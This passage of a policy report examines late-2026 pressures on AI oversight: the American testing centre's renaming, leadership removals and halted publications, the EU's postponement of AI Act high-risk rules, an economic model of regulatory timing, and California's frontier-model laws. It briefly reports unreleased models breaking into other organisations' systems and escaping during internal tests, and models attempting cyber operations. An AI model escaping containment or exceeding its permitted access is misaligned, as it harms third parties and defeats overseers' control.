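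So far the government has mostly encouraged risk in general terms. In September 2026 Healey instructed it to embrace risk where necessary to get things done. The examples given were a delayed railway and consultation about cat microchips, which few people would object to reducing. A regulator deciding whether an AI product may go on sale cannot tell whether such an instruction applies to that decision. Officials in the building department had the same difficulty before Grenfell.

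## The American AI testing centre and the White House

British ministers have mostly pressed regulators in public, through laws, letters and published scores. American officials have dealt less formally with their country's AI testing centre, and much of what they did became known only through leaks. The small centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff test AI models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws, often before release. Growth pressure only partly explains what happened to the centre in 2026. In April the White House reportedly forced out its new director. In June officials told its staff to stop publishing assessments of models, and by November the staff were reportedly answering to a White House office.

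### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden's administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order on AI. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, its mission was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, partly by evaluating advanced models. The leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Donald Trump repealed Biden's order after returning to office in 2025, but the Commerce Department kept the institute.

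In late May 2025 officials still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported. But on 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick was open about this growth pressure, but the institute had never limited any innovator, because it had no power to regulate.

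FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the centre's main role to be more or less the same, since its staff would still write guidance, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models. But the emphasis shifted, and the word "safety" appears in none of the six tasks that Lutnick's department gave the centre. Evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves less room for dangers that testers cannot yet show in an existing model. The centre was also to assess the state of international AI competition, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The same small staff therefore had to look for flaws in American companies' products and defend those companies' interests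 abroad.

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, but Burns held the post for only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a department official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, because the department could have formally replaced Burns on White House orders.

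The administration was already arguing about how to handle Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to banks. In May, while officials were drafting an executive order on such models, the White House told the centre to take down its announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

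### The June 2026 executive order and the publication halt

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process for testing frontier AI before release. It works in these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a risk threshold.
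2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

The order does not name the centre and only requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. It also specifies that none of this can be read as authorising compulsory licensing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a Washington lobbying firm, a draft that the administration rejected in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

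A week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's staff continued to test models and share results inside the government. The 60 days ran out at the beginning of August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

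That description goes too far. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The same month the centre and the British AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to NIST's news list, the centre was inviting comments in early December on draft guidance about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it. But the centre has stopped publishing assessments of American models, which would matter most to the American public, and recent items on NIST's list include none. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the centre found a new American model sound, found serious flaws in it, or never tested it.

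The centre also had little say in the June export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and the centre's staff appear to have tested one of them days before the controls began on 12 June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these evaluations seem to have had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

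### A resignation, a third name and a new reporting line

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as acting director of the centre (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary.

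The change in who supervises the staff matters more. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It answers directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

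On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

### Why officials acted as they did

The reporting supports several motives. Most of it rests on unnamed officials, who may have taken sides in the disputes they described.

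The wish for faster deployment best explains Lutnick's renaming, the shorter access period in the executive order and the clause against licensing, but it explains the publication halt poorly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency did it. He was worried about the kind of process that Cairncross and Bessent had just won. They had wanted security to count for more when models were evaluated, so the official reported to have ordered the halt did not favour less caution.

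National security secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the halt. If the centre reveals that a model can break into a well-defended network, or which prompts defeat the model's safeguards, attackers can use that information before the developer fixes the problem. A classified testing process is also harder to keep secret if a civilian office publishes results on the same models. These are good reasons to delay a report or remove its technical details, but weaker reasons to publish nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter left to the executive's discretion overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

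Publishing the flaws of Chinese models but not American ones protects sensitive information and also helps American companies sell their products, so the choice does not show which motive mattered more. Neither motive explains why the centre reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which it was assigned to study under Trump's own 2025 AI Action Plan.

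Rivalry between officials also played a part. Some in the administration saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. Others were annoyed because they believed the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. Nine days after the Journal's article described Cairncross and Bessent both as winners, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between them. An official competing for control of a policy has reason to stop another department from announcing results, whatever their views on growth or safety.

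The quarrel with Anthropic is the best-supported explanation for Burns's removal. Some officials told the Journal that the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. But the quarrel explains little else, because the publication halt covered every developer's models, and the announcement that the centre took down in May at the White House's direction concerned three of Anthropic's competitors.

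### Support from developers, and the case for moving closer

Several companies opposed the weakening of the centre, which suggests that companies were not behind it. In a policy blueprint published in early June, OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with developers. OpenAI and other companies also spoke to administration officials about preserving the centre's power.

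The companies had commercial reasons for supporting the centre. The likely alternative was testing by security agencies, which might judge a model risky and slow its release. A civilian centre that works by voluntary agreement and cannot block a product suits them better. Growth arguments can therefore favour a stronger testing body as well as a weaker one, and the companies' commercial motives do not discredit their support. However, the centre's staff are left dependent on political support from the firms whose products they test.

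Some people also defend the move towards the White House, and told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June make this plausible, because the centre's staff had technical evidence and the people making the decision barely used it. Britain's example also gives the argument some support. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that institute to have more influence across government than its American counterpart.

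Being near political leaders is therefore harmful only if those leaders can change or suppress findings. Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will do so to please the technology industry. None of the reporting shows that anyone has altered a finding, but officials have already shown they can keep findings from the public.

### Who controls the centre

Congress has voted money for the centre but has never passed a statute setting out its duties, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Lutnick announced the 2025 reform "under the direction of President Trump", according to a NIST presentation (2025). A president or commerce secretary can therefore rewrite the centre's purpose with a press release, and can change its name or move its staff just as easily.

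Measured against the four kinds of safeguard, the centre had almost nothing to lose:

- It had a task list in place of a legal mandate, and the list did not rank the search for dangers above the promotion of American industry.
- Its director had no fixed term and no removal protection, and the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals makes it doubtful that Congress could now add the latter.
- Its money came from an annual appropriation, with no levy or multi-year settlement to protect it.
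- Neither of its published task lists contained any performance indicator, for speed or for safety.

The centre did have a custom of publishing and a good reputation. As a civilian agency, it could share findings with the public and other researchers until officials instructed it to stop most of this. Many in Washington still think it has some of the government's best technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. That reputation may make officials reluctant to close the centre, but it did not stop them from leaving it out of decisions.

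The centre's place in the Commerce Department adds to the difficulty. The department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War departments because that mission could conflict with safety.

### What $10 million buys

The centre's regular allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the fiscal 2026 figure as "up to" $10 million, so the centre could receive less. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

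If one specialist costs $500,000 a year, including salary, overheads and computing, the regular allocation would pay for 20 people. They would have to test new models from several American and Chinese developers, write guidance, work on standards, and advise other agencies and foreign governments. They could not examine every important model in depth, and would have to choose which risks to leave untested.

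The safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models show signs of this. They list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported some flaws privately, which could explain part of the difference. But the lack of money would have limited its work even if no official had interfered.

### What Congress asked

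The first senator to object was Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre continue its mission and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that published results help American developers improve their models and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese ones. He accepted that the NSA should have a part in testing. He defended the centre almost entirely on the grounds of innovation and competition, which are also the usual grounds for weakening such a body.

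On 3 August, after developers disclosed that unreleased models had broken into other organisations' systems, five Democrats wrote to six senior officials (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standards and legal powers the administration used to restrict models, which agencies made the decisions, what role the centre had, and how a company could appeal. They wanted answers within 30 days and called for a framework set out in law. They too cited growth, warning that customers would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict their access to American ones.

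Two days later Jim Banks, a Republican senator, sent Bessent questions about the oversight of unreleased models, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Banks wrote to the Treasury rather than to the department that houses the testing centre, which suggests that senators thought the Treasury held the power.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked the most direct questions. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons why the two directors had left, why the centre had removed details of its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall, although the news reports from July describe Fall's departure as a resignation. The deadline for a reply was 1 September.

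### A bill that would give the centre a legal basis

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it inside NIST. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. If it had already been law, the bill would have prevented some of the events at the centre, but not those that drew the most criticism.

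| What happened | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| Lutnick rewrote the centre's tasks | Congress would set them in law, but without ranking the measurement of risks above American leadership in AI |
| Burns lost the director's job after four days | Nothing: the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term or removal protection |
| Officials stopped the publication of assessments | The director could publish "as the Director determines appropriate", but would have no duty to do so |
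| The executive order left the centre out | The White House would have to include the director whenever it convened agencies on AI policy |
| The centre received $10 million a year | The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate |

The publication clause is weaker than it looks. A director could lawfully defy an instruction to stay silent, but could be fired the next day. The centre would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had supplied, so a company could block publication of the details that explained an unfavourable result. No government could use the supplied information to regulate the company. The bill would give the centre no regulatory power, and the law would expire after five years.

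Under the bill, a future president could not abolish the centre simply by announcing it, and the centre's director could send findings directly to the National Security Council, which advises the president. The commerce secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on the centre's goals and the measures used to judge its work, though the bill does not require any of those goals or measures to concern safety.

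Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. He has also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the bill would have the centre certify independent verifiers, the private or non-profit bodies that would audit large developers. That would make the centre more like a regulator, since a large developer would have to hire an auditor the centre had approved.

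Neither proposal is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then take control of both houses. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said on 1 December that it was still unclear what form the party's work on AI would take.

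## The European Union's postponement of its AI Act rules

American officials could change the testing centre's work with an announcement because no statute protected it. The European Union (EU) has a detailed statute, the AI Act of 2024, so anyone who wants less caution than it requires has to persuade legislators to amend it. Legislators amended it in July 2026, postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. The amendment took effect six days before the first of those rules were due to apply.

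High-risk systems could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a medical device. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight, and show that each system meets the rules before they sell it.

### Who enforces the Act

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid of national and central control. In each of the 27 member states, a market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale. It can demand documents, evaluate a system and fine the company responsible. A notifying authority chooses the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. The AI Office in the European Commission, the EU's executive, is solely responsible for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie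 products such as ChatGPT.

The Act requires national authorities to be more independent than the AI Office. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money and expert staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether they have. The article does not set a term of office for the head of an authority or grounds for dismissal, so protection from removal depends on national law.

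Nothing similar protects the AI Office from the Commission's own leaders. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* placed the Office inside the Commission's digital department and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The decision also requires the Office to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI systems that "contribute to the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union", and does not rank this task below enforcement. The Office may therefore have to order a company to withdraw a model while helping European start-ups that have built products on that model.

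The EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from national governments, so they cannot lawfully tell the AI Office to drop a case. But the commissioners who decide on fines also answer for Europe's economic performance. The European Parliament had wanted more separation between the two roles. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* reports that in 2023 Parliament's negotiators proposed an office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament's formal position described the office as an independent body. The final Act instead defined it as a function of the Commission.

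### The pressure for a pause

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case for lighter digital rules in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report the Commission had requested. The report counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It argued that the cost of complying falls hardest on small European firms, while large foreign ones can afford it. A year later, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

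In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The companies included the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, but most were buyers of AI. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

The American government, which was also pressing its own states to give up AI laws, objected to European rules more broadly. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

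A strategic steer like those British ministers issue could not have changed dates written into the Act. Only the European Commission, which houses the AI Office, can normally propose EU legislation, so everyone who wanted new dates had to persuade it. On 19 November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.

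### What the amendment changed

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that in the original proposal, the new date for high-risk rules depended on when technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, replaced this with fixed dates. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force on 27 July.

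| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
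| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Part of the delay is permanent because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. Under the old dates, the exemption would have covered only tools on sale before August 2026. Companies update most AI products often, so many will lose the exemption, but a scoring system left unchanged could keep it for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

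The amendment also permanently loosened some rules. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn enough about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do. The definition of "safety component" now excludes software used solely for convenience or efficiency, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone.

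Other changes made the rules stricter. The Act now bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material, and developers face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office also gained sole authority over most AI systems made by the developer of their underlying model, and over those built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises and order companies to explain their systems.

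This transfer moves work from national authorities, which must be independent, to an office with no such requirement. A practical argument for it is that, as Christoph points out, 27 national regulators have enforced EU data protection law slowly and unevenly, partly because some lack resources. The amendment makes it harder for the Office to ignore a case quietly. If a national authority asks it to act against one of these systems, the Office must respond within four months and give reasons if it declines. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and any binding commitments it accepts from a company.

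### Necessary delay or concession to industry

The official reason for the new dates was that the institutions that were needed to apply the rules were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, can presume that it complies with the law. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and it risks a fine if a regulator disagrees. Large companies can pay lawyers to do this, but a ten-person start-up may leave the market.

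Preparations for the rules fell behind before the companies wrote their letter. The standards bodies had missed a first deadline in April 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's public list included contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Even the national sandboxes, which companies wanted, needed another year. If legislators had kept the August 2026 date, companies in many countries would have had binding duties before the standards were finished, and perhaps before there was a national authority to consult.

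But the institutions that cited the delays had caused some of them. The governments that voted for postponement in the Council had failed to set up authorities on time. The Commission was late too. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft at the end of July 2026, and the amendment's preamble lists missing guidance among the reasons for the delay. A government that dislikes a rule, or has other priorities, can delay preparing for it and then use the lack of preparation as a reason to postpone it. There is no evidence that any government did so deliberately.

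The official explanation also fits some of the dates less well than others. The rules for regulated products were not due until August 2027, so when legislators postponed them there was still a year left to finish the standards. Manufacturers of medical devices do need standards long before they sell a product, which is a reasonable argument for a delay, but it supports a shorter delay as well as it supports a full year. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started early if the standards were ready early. Parliament and the Council dropped that link and made the latest date the Commission had allowed for most systems the only one. This gave companies certainty, but it also gave them the longest delay the proposal allowed.

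The EU took machinery out of the Act's direct scope and weakened the duty to train staff, and late standards cannot explain either change. The amendment gives other reasons for them, such as overlapping rules and the burden on small firms, and openly mentions competitiveness and innovation. These are growth arguments, and elected legislators may act on them.

The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models and did not get one, which is evidence against the view that the EU simply gave in. Those rules bear most heavily on the American developers that Washington was defending. Most plausibly, the EU had to delay some high-risk rules in August 2026 because it had not prepared for them, and growth pressure made the delay longer and added permanent exemptions. On this evidence, the result does not amount to regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that the delay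 harmed the public overall or that lobbying produced it.

### A race between knowledge and political power

Legislators who postpone rules until they know more may by then lack the power to act, according to Callander (2025) in *Regulating AI*, a chapter written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation. Other economists had asked whether policymakers can learn about a technology's harms in time to prevent them, while Callander asks whether they will still be strong enough to act once they have learned.

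The argument assumes that nobody knows the best rules for a new technology at the outset. A legislature can impose the right rules on a familiar technology before the industry becomes powerful, but it has to learn what the right rules for AI are. Callander assumes that most of this learning comes from seeing people use the technology, so the industry has to grow before policymakers can know what to do. If laboratory tests could reveal every harm, the legislature could keep the industry small until the tests were complete.

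Growth then makes the industry politically stronger. Callander assumes that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, directly or through money and persuasion. An industry's strength depends on how many voters work in it or its supply chain, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it can spend, and whether its voters live where elections are close. A growing industry usually gains on several of these and uses that strength to get rules that suit it. Callander's example is cryptocurrency, whose largest firms became the biggest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

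As a result, if the industry's influence grows faster than policymakers' knowledge, policymakers discover the right rule when they can no longer pass it. The chapter contains no equations, but invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the chance that policymakers know the right rule rises each year while the chance that they could pass it falls. If we assume for simplicity that the two are independent, multiplying them gives the chance of getting the right rule in a given year.

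| Year | Policymakers know the right rule | They can still pass it | Chance of the right rule | Chance if an agency's power stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 28% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 20% | 48% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 54% |

Waiting from year 1 to year 2 raises policymakers' chance of getting the right rule from 24% to 32%, but waiting from year 3 to year 4 lowers it from 28% to 20%, even though they know more by then. A one-year postponement can therefore be sensible or harmful depending on its timing, and nobody can observe the values in the first two columns while the race is on. The illustration also leaves out any harm to people during the wait.

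The last column shows the effect of Callander's main remedy, giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes strong. If the agency's ability to act stays at 60% whatever the industry's size, waiting always improves the odds. Callander warns that the industry might capture such an agency, and suggests creating a new one for AI or choosing carefully which existing agency to empower. The European Parliament's 2023 proposal was closer to this remedy than the AI Office is. Another option is to keep the sources of political strength apart, for example by stopping the richest AI firms from merging with those that employ the most voters.

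If the model holds for the EU, the harm from the 16-month delay will exceed the harm done during those months, because the industry will be larger when the question returns. But the law remains in place, and its high-risk rules will take effect on the new dates unless another vote changes them. The industry's opponents therefore need only block a change, which is easier than passing a law. This gives them an advantage over their counterparts where the legislature has yet to act, though the EU has already postponed these rules once.

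The model may also fail because growth can cost an industry public sympathy, one of Callander's four sources of strength. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the industry as rattled by the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A serious accident could make strict rules easier to pass in year 5 than in year 1.

The industry does not always resist regulation. In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories backed a slower pace of development. Mondaq reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded by inviting the main developers to talks. This counts against a simple version of the model, though Callander also expects early leaders to lobby for standards that favour their own technology and keep rivals out.

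Callander's model also fits Europe imperfectly because the largest AI developers are American and have relatively few employees who vote in European elections. Much of the pressure on Brussels came from European companies that buy AI and from the United States government, which can threaten tariffs. The model does not include foreign governments. European legislators could face growing pressure even if the AI industry won no votes in Europe.

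### The AI Office in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the British and American testing bodies, the Office does not need the developer's permission to examine a model.

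The AI Office has few staff for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament before enforcement began that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people in late July. Days later, AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them work on advanced models, the number working on them would roughly double but still be about half of the 150 or more that Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported as probably necessary. Dagens PS blames slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot compete with AI companies' salaries.

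The Office's funding offers little protection. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. The 2026 amendment requires the Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's annual budget negotiations still decide the amount. The Office can recover the cost of investigating AI systems that break the rules, but this falls well short of levy funding because the money comes only after the Office has found a violation.

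The Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

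In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it plans to open formal proceedings against both, perhaps in December 2026, although the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The legal case is uncertain because the Act exempts some research, and the models escaped during internal tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research.

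Formal proceedings would also expose the Office to pressure from Washington. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and civil society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The commissioners deciding whether to proceed against OpenAI and Anthropic must also consider what American tariffs would do to European exporters, and the Act does not require them to keep the two questions separate.

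## American state AI laws under federal and industry pressure

European legislators loosened a law they had already enacted, while in California and New York most of the loosening happened before the frontier AI laws took effect, and the governors played the largest part. Each state's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither final law includes one. In December 2025 the federal government added pressure by threatening lawsuits and the loss of grants for states whose AI laws conflict with its policy.

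### California's veto and its second law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down fully. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on audits and on which models the law covered.

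*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the technology industry lobbied intensely against SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to selecting models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

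A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which also selects models by size. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so his objection to size thresholds cannot fully explain the veto. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers above the threshold. Still, Newsom had asked for better evidence in 2024, and he got some before signing from an expert group he convened. The new bill followed the group's June 2025 report. A law that mostly requires disclosure also does less damage if its threshold covers the wrong companies.

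Under the 2025 law, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The law sets no standard for what the framework must achieve, so the state can punish a company for violating its framework but not for writing a weak one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill further to address opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups opposed it and three others wanted more amendments.

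### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

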